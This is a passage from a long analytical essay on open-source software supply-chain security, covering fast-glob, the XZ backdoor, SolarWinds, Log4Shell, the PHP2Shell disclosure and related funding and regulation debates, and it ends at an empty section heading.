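fast-glob is a component that finds and sorts files for other programs. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Russia-based Yandex employee oversees open-source software approved for DOD use* (2025), more than 5,000 projects use it and programmers download it some 70 million times a week. The security company Hunted Labs found it in at least 30 ready-made software packages at the Defense Department. Iron Bank, the department's store of vetted components, also listed it. Its sole maintainer, Denis Malinochkin, works in Russia for Yandex, a technology company with extensive ties to the Kremlin.

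Nobody had found any malicious code in fast-glob. Malinochkin told the reporters that he had run the project for more than seven years, since before he joined Yandex, and that nobody had ever asked him to hide a change in it. Hunted Labs was concerned that Russia's security service could force him to cooperate, though it did not accuse him of disloyalty. George Barnes, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, agreed that Malinochkin "might be totally fine" but said he was subject to laws outside his control. Barnes is now a president at Red Cell Partners, which lists Hunted Labs among its companies.

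Hayden Smith, a co-founder of Hunted Labs, also thought it extremely risky for so many people to rely on a project with one maintainer. This is a better argument than the one about geography, since a maintainer in any country can lose a password, fall ill or hand the project to the wrong person. It also suggests an easier remedy than vetting nationalities. The Pentagon could keep its own copy of fast-glob and have someone read each change before accepting it.

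In a memorandum of 18 July, the month before the story appeared, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon not to buy hardware or software "susceptible to adversarial foreign influence" that put its missions at risk (Department of Defense, 2025). He named China and Russia, and told officials to check that all the department's information technology was secure against supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or a supplier it trusts. The memorandum does not mention open source. Taken literally, "susceptible" could cover almost any program developed by a public project, so how widely the order applies depends largely on how officials judge the risk to a mission.

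The scandal behind the memorandum concerned a proprietary vendor. *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (Dudley and Burke, 2025) reports that Microsoft had used engineers in China to service the Pentagon's cloud systems for nearly a decade. Top Pentagon officials said they had not known. A law that President Trump signed in December 2025 now bars engineers in China and other adversarial countries from that work. The Pentagon found out who was maintaining its cloud only through investigative journalists, whereas anyone could look up who maintained fast-glob.

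In 2026, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* directed the Pentagon's chief information officer to report by 1 December 2026 on how to secure the department's open-source supply chain. The report must assess how well the department can see which components its systems use, and identify any that an adversary owns, controls or influences. The direction is a committee instruction, not a statute, and it doesn't prohibit anything. The committee cited the Space Development Agency's work as an example. Hunted Labs has a contract with that agency, and Smith praised the committee's language in CyberScoop's *Open-source security is posing challenges governments can’t easily solve*.

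### Why nationality is a weak filter

Alex Zenia, chief technology officer of the security company Edera, told CyberScoop that excluding China from open source made little sense. People there contribute good work, she said, and no government can spy on every maintainer. She would rather set up highly classified systems separately, so that they stay protected if a component turns out to be malicious.

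Suppose that 20,000 people maintain the components a government uses, and that 1,000 of them openly live in Russia or China. Ten of the 20,000 are saboteurs. Three live openly in those countries, and seven use false identities that place them elsewhere. Saboteurs then make up 0.3 per cent of the people openly living in Russia or China and about 0.04 per cent of the rest, so location is some evidence of risk. But a ban on maintainers known to live in those countries would exclude 997 honest people and leave seven of the ten saboteurs in place. It would also give future saboteurs another reason to lie about where they live.

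Political loyalties can also motivate sabotage against Russia. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, Krebs on Security (2022) reported that users of vue-cli, a popular tool for building websites, had found a new component in it designed to wipe the files of anyone with a Russian or Belarusian internet address. A system that screened for Russian developers would not have flagged it.

An attacker can also exploit fast-glob's reputation without Malinochkin's help. In August 2026 somebody published a package called fast-glob-fast, which gave the real project's address as its own. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-14177* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, the package's installation script tampered with the file that lists which keys allow remote login to the computer. Anyone who installed it by confusing the two names could have given a stranger remote access.

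The coercion argument still holds, because even an honest maintainer can be coerced. A back door that waits for an outside message is of little use on an isolated network, but isolation does not stop hostile code from deleting files on a chosen date. Warships and power grids also can't be fully isolated, because they have to communicate with other systems. A sensible agency would isolate what it can. For everything else, it would apply Smith's test of how many people control each component, and ask about location only where one person could change the code unseen.

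### How the XZ attacker earned trust

XZ Utils is a data compression tool included in almost every Linux system. Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, had maintained it for years without pay. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement, and then kept sending useful ones.

In the spring of 2022, other accounts with no apparent history elsewhere began complaining on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow, and said he should let someone else take over. Investigators suspect that the same people ran all of these accounts. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, that XZ was an unpaid hobby project, and that Tan might take on a bigger role. By early 2023, Tan could approve changes and publish releases.

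The attack came in February 2024, in two parts. Tan first added files to the public repository, which holds a project's source code and the record of every change online. They looked like compressed data for testing the program, including one deliberately damaged file, which is normal because a decompression program has to cope with damaged files. A hidden program was scrambled inside them, but a human reader would see only meaningless bytes, and it did nothing unless something unpacked it.

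The instructions for unpacking it were in a build script, a file that controls how a computer turns source code into a program. Tan left those lines out of the public repository and put them only in the release archive, which Linux distributors download to build their own copies. Release archives often contain automatically generated build files that aren't in the repository, so an extra script did not look strange. Someone who read every line in the repository would still have missed the ones that set off the attack.

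When a distributor built XZ from the archive, the script checked that it was running on the right kind of system and then merged the hidden program into XZ's library. The target was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not need XZ, but Debian, Fedora and some other Linux distributions had modified it to work with a system component that loaded the XZ library. Once loaded, the hidden code took over part of the check on login keys. Anyone with the attacker's secret key could then run commands on the server without an account.

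### Half a second

In March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was measuring small differences in speed on a test version of Debian when he noticed that failed logins were using too much processor time. Login attempts were taking 0.8 seconds instead of about 0.3. He also remembered odd memory errors from a few weeks earlier. He traced the delay to the XZ library, found the lines that were in the archive but not in the repository, and published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after the first compromised release.

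By then the poisoned versions had reached the testing and development branches of Debian, the development and pre-release versions of Fedora, and a few fast-moving distributions such as openSUSE Tumbleweed. They had not reached the stable releases of Debian or Red Hat Enterprise Linux, which governments and companies are much more likely to run. Tan was trying to get them there, and had spent weeks urging a Fedora developer to include the new version. Nobody has publicly confirmed a break-in through the back door.

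Advocates of open code point out that Freund, who had no connection to XZ, could trace half a second of delay to its cause and show everyone the evidence. The attackers had spent more than two years on the project, and their back door was exposed five weeks after its release. Critics answer that nobody found it by reading code. Freund noticed the back door because it was slow, and a faster version might have gone into the stable releases. Both arguments seem right, since public code did little to keep the back door out but helped a great deal once somebody was suspicious.

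The case also gives limited support to Cotton, who cited it in his letter. It shows that someone patient will take over a project to reach its users, but nobody has publicly established who did. Tan's name and the time zone on most of the changes suggested China, but a few changes carried Eastern European time zones, and any of these details could have been planted. Anyone checking Tan's nationality would have had only a false name to go on. It would have been more useful to ask why one exhausted volunteer was responsible for software on so many servers, which is partly a question of funding.

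### The Minnesota test

XZ had almost no reviewers, but Linux has thousands of contributors and a formal system of review. Two researchers at the University of Minnesota, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, tested whether that was enough to catch sabotage. They looked for places in the Linux kernel where most of the conditions for a vulnerability already existed, then wrote small patches that each fixed a minor bug but also added the missing condition. In 2020 they sent a handful of these patches to the kernel's maintainers under false names, planning to warn them before anyone merged the code.

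Their paper, which became public before a 2021 conference, presented the test as proof that such "hypocrite commits" were feasible. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board reviewed the emails and disagreed, concluding that the kernel's developers had caught or ignored every invalid patch sent under the false names. The maintainers, who had not agreed to be experimented on, were furious. One of them, Greg Kroah-Hartman, announced in April 2021 that he would reject contributions from the university, and the researchers withdrew the paper.

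A few patches can't establish a detection rate, whichever account is right. The clean-up afterwards produced better evidence. Kernel developers re-examined 435 earlier contributions from people at the university, nearly all made in good faith, and found 39 that were wrong and still needed fixing. Reviewers had therefore missed errors in about 9 per cent of these patches, which suggests that a saboteur's patch would also have a reasonable chance of passing review if it looked like an honest mistake.

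*S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports a discussion among 12 people from six US government agencies in July 2025. Participants said that an attacker could copy a flaw from the examples in a public catalogue of common programming weaknesses and later claim it was a mistake. One participant said that in practice nobody was reviewing open-source code, so agencies needed to examine either the people submitting changes or the changes themselves. Some organisations already check the identity of every maintainer. Other participants thought this went against how open source works, because a contributor may have a long public reputation but no known legal name.

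### Attacks that spread through package repositories

Attackers who can't wait two years can steal a maintainer's password instead. Programmers get most of their components from package repositories, public services that store finished packages for other programs to download automatically. The largest is npm, which is for JavaScript. Anyone with a maintainer's login can publish a new version there without changing the project's public source code.

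In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud automated this. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for passwords and access keys and published what it found. It used any npm keys to release infected versions of the victim's own packages, which spread the worm to their users. CISA reported that the worm had compromised more than 500 packages. A second version in November infected nearly 800 and exposed stolen data in more than 25,000 public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This version ran before installation had finished, so it could work even if the developer cancelled or the installation failed.

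Attackers also used quieter methods in 2026. Microsoft's *33 malicious npm packages abuse dependency confusion profile developer environments* (2026) describes packages that an attacker published under three aliases on 28 and 29 May. Their names imitated the internal components of real companies. In dependency confusion, a badly configured build system looking for an internal component may fetch the public impostor instead. These packages gathered information about the machines that installed them. In July, DiMolfetta's *Amazon uncovers broad North Korean hacking campaign against open-source software* (2026) reported findings that tied one North Korean group to four compromises going back to 2025.

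Other totals can be much larger. BakerHostetler's *Recent Inquiry from Senate Intelligence Committee Chair Puts Spotlight on Security Concerns*, a law firm's commentary on Cotton's letter, mentions a scanning company's claim to have found hundreds of thousands of malicious packages. Such a total includes every malicious package found, whether or not anyone installed it, and one poisoned version of fast-glob could matter more than thousands of packages that nobody downloads.

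These attacks harm operators who update at once. A participant in the discussion that Hamer and colleagues describe mentioned the simple defence of waiting between a day and several weeks before installing a new release, so that somebody else discovers the problem first. A two-week wait would avoid many poisoned packages, since repositories usually remove them quickly once someone reports them, but it would not have been long enough for XZ. It also leaves known vulnerabilities open for two more weeks. Agencies can reduce this conflict by installing urgent security fixes after a closer check and delaying all other updates.

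New versions of libexpat reach the RTU500 controllers slowly, which has the same effect by accident. The delay would probably have kept out a sabotaged release that lasted only a month.

### SolarWinds and Juniper

Proprietary software can be sabotaged too, even though its buyers usually know who supplied it. Hackers whom the US government later identified as Russian foreign intelligence broke into the system that compiled Orion, a network-monitoring product from the American company SolarWinds. They installed a program there that waited for a build to start, swapped one source file for an altered copy, and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds then digitally signed the result and sent it to customers as a routine update.

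Up to 18,000 organisations installed the compromised updates from March 2020 onwards. The attackers broke further into a much smaller number, including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security company FireEye discovered the back door in December while investigating a break-in on its own network. A SolarWinds engineer reading Orion's stored source code would have found nothing wrong, just as readers of XZ's repository found nothing wrong.

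Hostile code stayed hidden for longer at Juniper Networks. In December 2015 the company announced that an internal review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. One change, present since 2013, had added a master password that let anyone who knew it take control of the firewall. The password was disguised as text programmers use for debugging.

A second change, made in 2012, was harder to spot. The firewalls encrypted private connections using random numbers generated by a method called Dual EC, which relies on a published constant. Whoever chooses the constant can pick one that lets them predict the "random" numbers and read the encrypted traffic. Somebody had replaced Juniper's constant with another. A reviewer would have seen only one long string of digits replaced by another, and the firewalls kept working normally.

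Soon after the announcement, outsiders without access to the source code found the master password by comparing the repaired firmware with the old version. Cryptographers, including Rescorla, later used the same method to reconstruct how the second change worked. Outsiders can inspect closed products, but in this case they started only after Juniper had told everyone where to look.

The back door in Juniper's encryption lasted more than three years, the one in Orion about nine months, and the one in XZ five weeks. Three cases are too few to show whether proprietary or open-source software hides sabotage better, and they exclude any back doors hidden well enough to escape discovery. They do show that having a known, accountable vendor does not always keep saboteurs out. In the discussion that Hamer and colleagues report, agency staff said they know who supplies their proprietary software but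 cannot see how it is made. They can see the work that goes into open-source software, but often cannot tell who did it.

### Thompson's compiler

In both XZ and Orion, the program that people ran did not match the source code that people could read, a problem that reading the source cannot fix. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, had explained the extent of this problem in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

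Thompson's attack targets the compiler. The attacker alters it so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password of the attacker's choosing. The login program's source stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source will see the change. So the attacker adds a second alteration, which makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both alterations whenever it compiles a new copy of itself. The attacker compiles this version once and then deletes both alterations from the source. When the altered compiler compiles that clean source, the new compiler still contains both alterations and still adds the secret password to the login program, though neither program's source shows any sign of it.

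Thompson concluded that checking source code cannot make a program trustworthy if the tools that built it are not. That is true, but it shows only that such sabotage is possible, not that it is common. An attacker would also find it hard to keep the sabotage working as the compiler changed over the years.

In the 2000s, the computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a partial answer called diverse double-compiling. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated maker's compiler, which produces a new compiler that should behave as the source describes. The tester then compiles the same source with this new compiler and compares the output, bit by bit, with what the suspect compiler produces from its own source. If the two match, the suspect contains nothing that its source does not show, unless the suspect and the unrelated compiler hide the same malicious code.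 The method needs the compiler's source code and a build process that gives the same output each time, and few proprietary vendors offer customers both.

### What Britain could not match

Britain faced a more ordinary version of the problem with Huawei. In 2010 the company opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where security-cleared staff could examine the source code of equipment it sold to British telephone networks. Huawei paid for the centre, and a board led by British cybersecurity officials oversaw its work from 2014.

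The staff could read the code Huawei gave them, but for years they could not show that it was the code running in British networks, because the compiled output did not match the shipped product. The board said in its 2018 report that this shortcoming was one reason it could give only limited assurance about the risk to national security. Its 2019 report also described poor control over components. One product contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, from four different versions, and more than 300 partial copies, so fixing a flaw reliably would have meant first finding the affected copies.

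British officials blamed these defects on poor engineering, not interference by the Chinese state. The distinction matters less to an operator than it might seem, because a saboteur could hide a deliberate change in a product that its own maker can't reproduce from its source code. The Huawei case shows why visitors to Microsoft's transparency centres should insist on comparing files compiled from the source code with the ones Microsoft ships.

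### Builds that anyone can repeat

A reproducible build lets anyone confirm that a finished program came from the published source code. Ordinarily, two people who compile the same source get slightly different files, because the process records the time, the folder it ran in or the order in which it read its inputs. If the developers remove these differences, independent builders should get identical files. Each builder can then publish a short digital fingerprint of the result. If an attacker breaks into one builder's machine and alters the program, as happened at SolarWinds, that builder's fingerprint will not match the others.

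This method is well established in a few projects. The Tor Browser, which hides its users' locations, has had reproducible builds for more than a decade. Debian has done the most among large distributions, and in its tests well over 90% of its packages come out identical when built twice. That figure overstates what users can count on, because two matching test builds do not prove that the copy Debian distributes also matches. More recently, volunteers have begun rebuilding the distributed packages and comparing the results with Debian's copies. This check protects users only if several independent people run it and someone acts when the results differ.

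Coverage outside the Linux distributions is far thinner. Participants at the agency meeting had seen some success with isolating the build process from outside interference, but they considered tools for recording each step of a build too hard to use. In January 2025, a US executive order required suppliers to provide machine-readable evidence of a program's provenance, meaning who made it, from what, and how. Hamer and colleagues write that a later order that year withdrew the requirement because nobody had thought it through. One participant said the simpler declarations that suppliers already signed were like certifying that a kitchen is clean, when a cook can still make dangerous food in it.

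Reproducible builds alone would not have stopped the XZ attack, because every distributor that used the release archive would have built the same back door and got the same fingerprint. Someone would also have had to compare the archive with the public repository, or build directly from the repository. The comparison is easy to automate and would have exposed the extra lines in the script on the first day, but a reviewer would still have had to recognise that they did not belong there.

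A power company with an RTU500 cannot run any of these checks. It can read libexpat's source and build the library, but Hitachi Energy's firmware is closed, so the company cannot rebuild the firmware to confirm which version of libexpat it contains or what else it includes.

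## Who repairs the flaws, and who pays

A power company that can't rebuild the firmware in its Hitachi Energy controllers can't repair a flaw in libexpat, an open-source library the firmware uses. It has to wait for libexpat's maintainer to fix the flaw and then for Hitachi Energy to update the firmware. The controllers remain vulnerable until the company installs that update, so a quick fix by the maintainer may do little to protect them.

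| Step | Open-source component | Proprietary product |
|---|---|---|
| Check that a reported flaw is real | Maintainer, often a volunteer | Vendor's staff |
| Write and test the patch | Maintainer, or anyone who offers one | Vendor's staff |
| Publish it | Maintainer, usually as source code | Vendor, as an update ready to install |
| Build it into finished products | Linux distributors and manufacturers | Vendor |
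| Install it | Operator | Operator, or the vendor if it runs the service |

Repairing open-source software usually takes more steps, and many of the people involved have no duty to act. But there are also more ways to get a delayed repair made, because a distributor can write a missing patch itself, as Firebird's developers did for InterBase. Customers of a proprietary vendor can only press it to hurry, but a vendor that runs its software as an online service can repair it for everybody at once. Proprietary products also contain open-source components, so many repairs have to go through both the open-source and the proprietary process.

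### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to keep a log, a running record of what they do. Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation, a US charity, maintain it. In 2013 they accepted a feature that let a log entry contain an instruction to fetch something from another computer. Programs often log text that strangers send them, such as a user name. An attacker could therefore type such an instruction into a login box, and Log4j would download code from the attacker's server and run it.

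Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba's cloud business, privately reported a flaw in the logging library Log4j to Apache on 24 November 2021. By the end of the month, the volunteer maintainers' work on a fix was visible in the public repository. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, later found signs of attacks dating from 1 December. Those attackers may have noticed the fix or found the flaw independently. On 9 December somebody published a working exploit, and Apache announced a patched version the next day, 16 days after Chen's report. The patch was incomplete, and the volunteers needed three more releases by 28 December to deal with related flaws.

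For most organisations, the work began after Log4j itself was fixed. Manufacturers had to find out which of their products contained Log4j, often as a dependency of a dependency, and issue their own updates. Operators had to find those products and install the updates. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on this, or about 16 years of work for one person.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated serious incidents, reported on Log4Shell in July 2022. According to CyberScoop, the board concluded that swift action by industry and government had averted a disaster. It also said the incident had exposed risks specific to the "thinly-resourced, volunteer-based open source community", which could not afford to have experts audit its code. The board found that a focused review in 2013 could have caught the dangerous feature, but the volunteers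 lacked the security resources to do one. The board knew of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure through Log4j, but expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for at least a decade.

The board's finding about resources is fair, but it explains why the flaw got into Log4j better than why it stayed in other people's systems. In February 2022, Iranian government hackers used Log4Shell to break into a US federal agency through VMware Horizon, a proprietary product that contained Log4j. The Log4j volunteers and VMware had both released fixes two months earlier, and CISA had ordered agencies to deal with the flaw before Christmas.

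### Microsoft and the stolen key

The board's April 2024 report examined a failure under the opposite arrangement, in which one wealthy company is responsible for everything. In 2023, hackers linked to China used one of Microsoft's cryptographic signing keys to forge the digital passes that let people into their accounts. They got into the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations, and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

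Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it years before. It had been replacing such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to an outage. Another error let a key meant for consumer accounts open government ones. The State Department discovered the intrusion through detailed logs that it paid extra for, and told Microsoft. Microsoft then published a theory of how the hackers had stolen the key. It later found no evidence for the theory but did not correct its account for months. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul.

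Ballmer had argued in 2003 that customers were safer with a company they could hold accountable. In this case customers knew whom to blame, and Microsoft's president accepted responsibility before Congress. But they could not check beforehand whether Microsoft was replacing its keys, and the government could not easily move its email elsewhere. Unlike the Log4j volunteers, Microsoft could protect every customer by blocking the stolen key itself, without waiting for anyone to install anything.

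The cases are good evidence that paying a vendor does not ensure careful maintenance, though they are not a controlled comparison, because one involved a coding mistake in a free library and the other a stolen key for a paid service. The board may not produce more evidence soon, because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

### More reports than repairs

AI models have sped up finding flaws far more than disclosing or fixing them. A scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using its Mythos model defensively, found 6,202 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. According to CyberScoop, by 22 May 2026 the programme had disclosed only 502 of these to maintainers, who had patched 75.

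Maintainers had fixed about 15 per cent of the flaws they had been told about, and about 1 per cent of all those found. Most of the backlog was 5,700 findings that the project had not yet passed on to them.

Some of the lag is normal, because a person should check an AI finding before sending it to a volunteer, and a careful patch can take weeks. The count also came soon after the project's announcement, so the 15 per cent does not show how many of the flaws will eventually be repaired. But the backlog is dangerous, because anyone with a similar model may find the same flaws.

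Maintainers first complained about the quality of vulnerability reports made with AI. Daniel Stenberg, the creator of curl, a data-transfer program used by a vast number of devices, ended its cash rewards for vulnerability reports in January 2026 because so many were worthless. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, writes that from the spring more of the reports were right, but there were too many of them. Linus Torvalds said in May that the Linux kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. OpenSSL's team went from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. If each took three hours to assess, the team would need 210 hours a month, more than one full-time job, without counting the time to write patches.

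AI can also write patches. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026), which summarises an article written for the Association for Computing Machinery, reports that Google's CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025. But a maintainer still has to judge each fix, and an application built from many components may need a new release of every affected component, one after another. So AI-written patches relieve the shortage of programmers more than the shortage of people trusted to accept changes. The XZ attack showed why projects can't solve the second shortage by simply trusting more people.

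### The PHP emergency

About 70 per cent of websites run on PHP, an open-source programming language. In October 2026, an emergency tested each stage of the process for repairing its flaws.

In 2024 Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which funds open-source infrastructure, paid for PHP's first outside security audit in years. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer fixing one of the audit's findings noticed signs of a deeper problem. If a request reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave data half-finished and later treat it as valid. The team suspected that an attacker could exploit this but found no way to do so.

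Every proposed fix would have broken existing programs, created new ways to crash a server, or required changes to many extensions that other people maintained. The security team made decisions by consensus, but its members could not agree and feared choosing wrongly. Work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation has called the delay "a structural failure" and blames both the way the team made decisions and its lack of resources.

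On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began another audit, as part of an OpenAI programme for open-source projects. On 11 August one of its researchers reported a working attack that used the 2024 problem to take over a server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day, and the security company Wiz sent further methods of attack on 24 August. Rescorla had argued that disclosure is worthwhile only if somebody else is likely to find the same flaw. Two teams found this one, though both were working within the same programme and probably with similar tools.

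The repair took ten weeks. Dusch, an engineer working with the foundation, explains in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) that the same mistake could occur in many places in the code, and that missing one would have meant another emergency release. Three developers, whom the foundation pays full time, stopped all other work to find every instance.

The PHP project publishes source code, but most people install a version that someone else has packaged. The team therefore gave the patch early to distributors such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat under an embargo, an agreement to publish nothing before a set time. The team also helped adapt the fix for old versions that PHP no longer supported. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large hosting companies that the team did not know, and firewall providers prepared rules to block attacks on sites that had not yet updated.

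Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack two days before the planned release, and that the video kept circulating after the company deleted it. The foundation brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on Wednesday 21 October. More than six hours before that, Chainguard, a company that sells secured open-source packages, published its own patched versions, so anyone could study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it.

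Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said that reports of exploits had justified acting early. Barnes replied in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (2026) that the reports did not hold up. Evidence from Amazon, reproduced in Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026), gives Lorenc some support. Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, by someone who had either obtained the details or found the flaw independently, and more attempts from about 02:00 UTC on the 21st. But Amazon could not tell whether any of them would have worked on a real system. Early publication helped Chainguard's customers but put everyone else at greater risk, which embargoes are meant to prevent.

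Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that Wednesday. *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that operators spent the day trying to work out whether they ran PHP, where to get the corrected package and how to check that it was installed. Cloudflare counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful ones by the next day (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*).

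The mass break-ins many people expected did not follow. By 26 October a researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* notes that the researcher had set them up to make the attack easy. The attack is harder on a busy server because requests from other visitors disturb the memory the attacker is trying to arrange. The security firm Trail of Bits had a private exploit that its chief executive described as reliable against ordinary servers, so the difficulty may have delayed attacks more than it prevented them.

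The security company Dream made the most serious claim. Dream Research's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) describes files left by an apparently Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that took full control of 25 machines in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Some belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. The machines ran firewall software from a large vendor that Dream did not name, so the attackers apparently used a flaw in open-source code to break into a commercial security product. The account rests on Dream's own findings, and Dream used it to promote one of its products.

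In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether PHP2Shell had been a real emergency or an overreaction. The warnings and prepared patches probably helped to limit the damage, so the limited damage doesn't show that the alarm was mistaken. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits coordinated disclosure most and luck second, and admits expecting a wave of mass hacks. The danger is not over. Greig reports a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions the project no longer supports. Cisco's researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

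### The European law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts the main burden on manufacturers, the companies that sell products with digital elements in the EU under their own name. From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer must check the components it builds in, keep an SBOM and handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must tell the maintainer and share any fix it writes. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

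The reporting rules started earlier, on 11 September 2026, according to *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026). A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Both go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

Open-source projects get lighter treatment. A "steward" is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. It must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but it faces no penalties. A volunteer who publishes code without making a business of it has no duties.

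This is a sensible answer to Log4Shell. The manufacturers earned money from products containing Log4j and had customers they could reach, while the volunteers had neither. The duty to send fixes back to the project could also bring maintainers help they could never demand. But they may also have more work if thousands of manufacturers ask them how each library meets the law.

The reporting deadlines would have helped the substations less. They apply only once a manufacturer knows that someone is exploiting a flaw, so Hitachi Energy would not have had to announce January's libexpat flaws any sooner unless attackers had used them. The firewall vendor in Dream's account, if it sells in the EU, would have had to send a warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks. Such warnings go to officials first, and dozens of security experts objected in 2023 that a government store of unpatched flaws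 would attract spies. The objection is reasonable, but delaying reports would leave officials unable to warn other operators under attack.

### What money can buy

Funding for open source is unevenly distributed. The article that Zorz summarises compares the Linux Foundation's income in 2024, about $292 million, with the Apache Software Foundation's $2.4 million. Apache hosts Log4j and hundreds of other projects. The totals don't measure what either foundation spends on security, but they show that a project's budget has little to do with how well known its users are.

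After the PHP emergency, Quintin argued in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (2026), written for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, that corporations should give projects both money and people. Quintin described PHP as dependent on a few volunteers working in their free time, which understates the role of the PHP Foundation's paid developers, who made it possible to repair PHP in ten weeks.

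Stenberg is more doubtful. He told CyberScoop that open source gets too little effort and money, but he also said that grants like Germany's do not always help maintainers fix flaws faster, and that the effect depends on the size of the project. A small team may have only one or two people who understand the code well enough to change it safely. A grant can't quickly produce another, and an audit it pays for gives the existing maintainers more work.

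PHP's experience supports both views. German money paid for the audit that led to the first sign of the flaw in 2024, but it did not settle the argument over how to repair it. The team settled that only after a working attack made further delay harder to defend than any of the fixes, and it has since begun to let a majority decide. Once the team had to act, money mattered a great deal because it let people who already knew the code work only on the repair. The foundation had also hired staff to sort incoming reports, which was useful because it published 15 vulnerabilities between July and mid-October and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

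A funder should ask what is holding a project up before deciding what to pay for. libexpat had known flaws, and its maintainer, Pipping, had no time to fix them. Munich's salary gave him that time, whereas another audit would have added to his list of flaws. The weakness of the arrangement is that it ends after six months, while the library will need repairs for as long as anyone uses it.

### Coalitions, and one body for disclosure

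Between May and July 2026, companies and foundations announced at least five schemes to speed up repairs. Poireault lists IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell, Chainguard's Athena, the Linux Foundation's Akrites, an alliance of financial firms called OSERA, and Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance. In July the US government added Gold Eagle, a planned clearinghouse that is to receive reports of vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure and coordinate the patches.

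These schemes have more money and engineers than volunteer projects do, and they are clearly needed. Chainguard's security chief told Poireault that banks had contacted the company because they were using AI to find flaws they were not equipped to fix. IBM, which runs a clearinghouse as part of Lightwell, stressed in October that after a flaw is found, somebody still has to assess the risk, find a usable fix and get it into the affected software. *Open-source security rests on understanding risks, scaling fixes* (Geller, 2026) reports this as the first in a series of IBM studies.

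But Lightwell's stated purpose is to serve Red Hat's business customers. A company may sensibly pay to have its own copy of a library repaired first, while a hospital that downloads the free version waits. Whether everyone else benefits depends on the sponsor sending its fix back to the project and the maintainer having time to review it. Five schemes may also send one maintainer five reports of the same flaw, the problem Torvalds complained about.

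Lorenc has instead proposed that a single neutral non-profit, perhaps with some government money, receive reports and pass them on through one pipeline. He told CyberScoop that projects have no systematic way to handle disclosures and that some maintainers cannot be reached. The non-profit would also decide when to "fork" a neglected project, which means copying its code and giving the copy to new maintainers.

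The pipeline is the better half of the proposal because one office could merge duplicate reports, test them before they reached a volunteer, and keep a list of distributors to warn. The PHP team had to assemble much of that list during the emergency, with help from OpenAI and Wiz. But a central store of unpatched flaws would be valuable to any intelligence service, and the body would need a way to punish members who published early. Lorenc's own company published early four months after CyberScoop's article.

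Forking is harder to centralise. An open-source licence lets anyone copy a project, but nobody can make distributors and manufacturers switch to the copy, so the authority's decision to fork would work only if they trusted the authority. Replacing a slow maintainer under pressure is also risky, since that is how XZ Utils came under hostile control. The authority could check new maintainers more carefully than strangers on a mailing list would, but it would have to resist the same pressure to act quickly.

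### The American course

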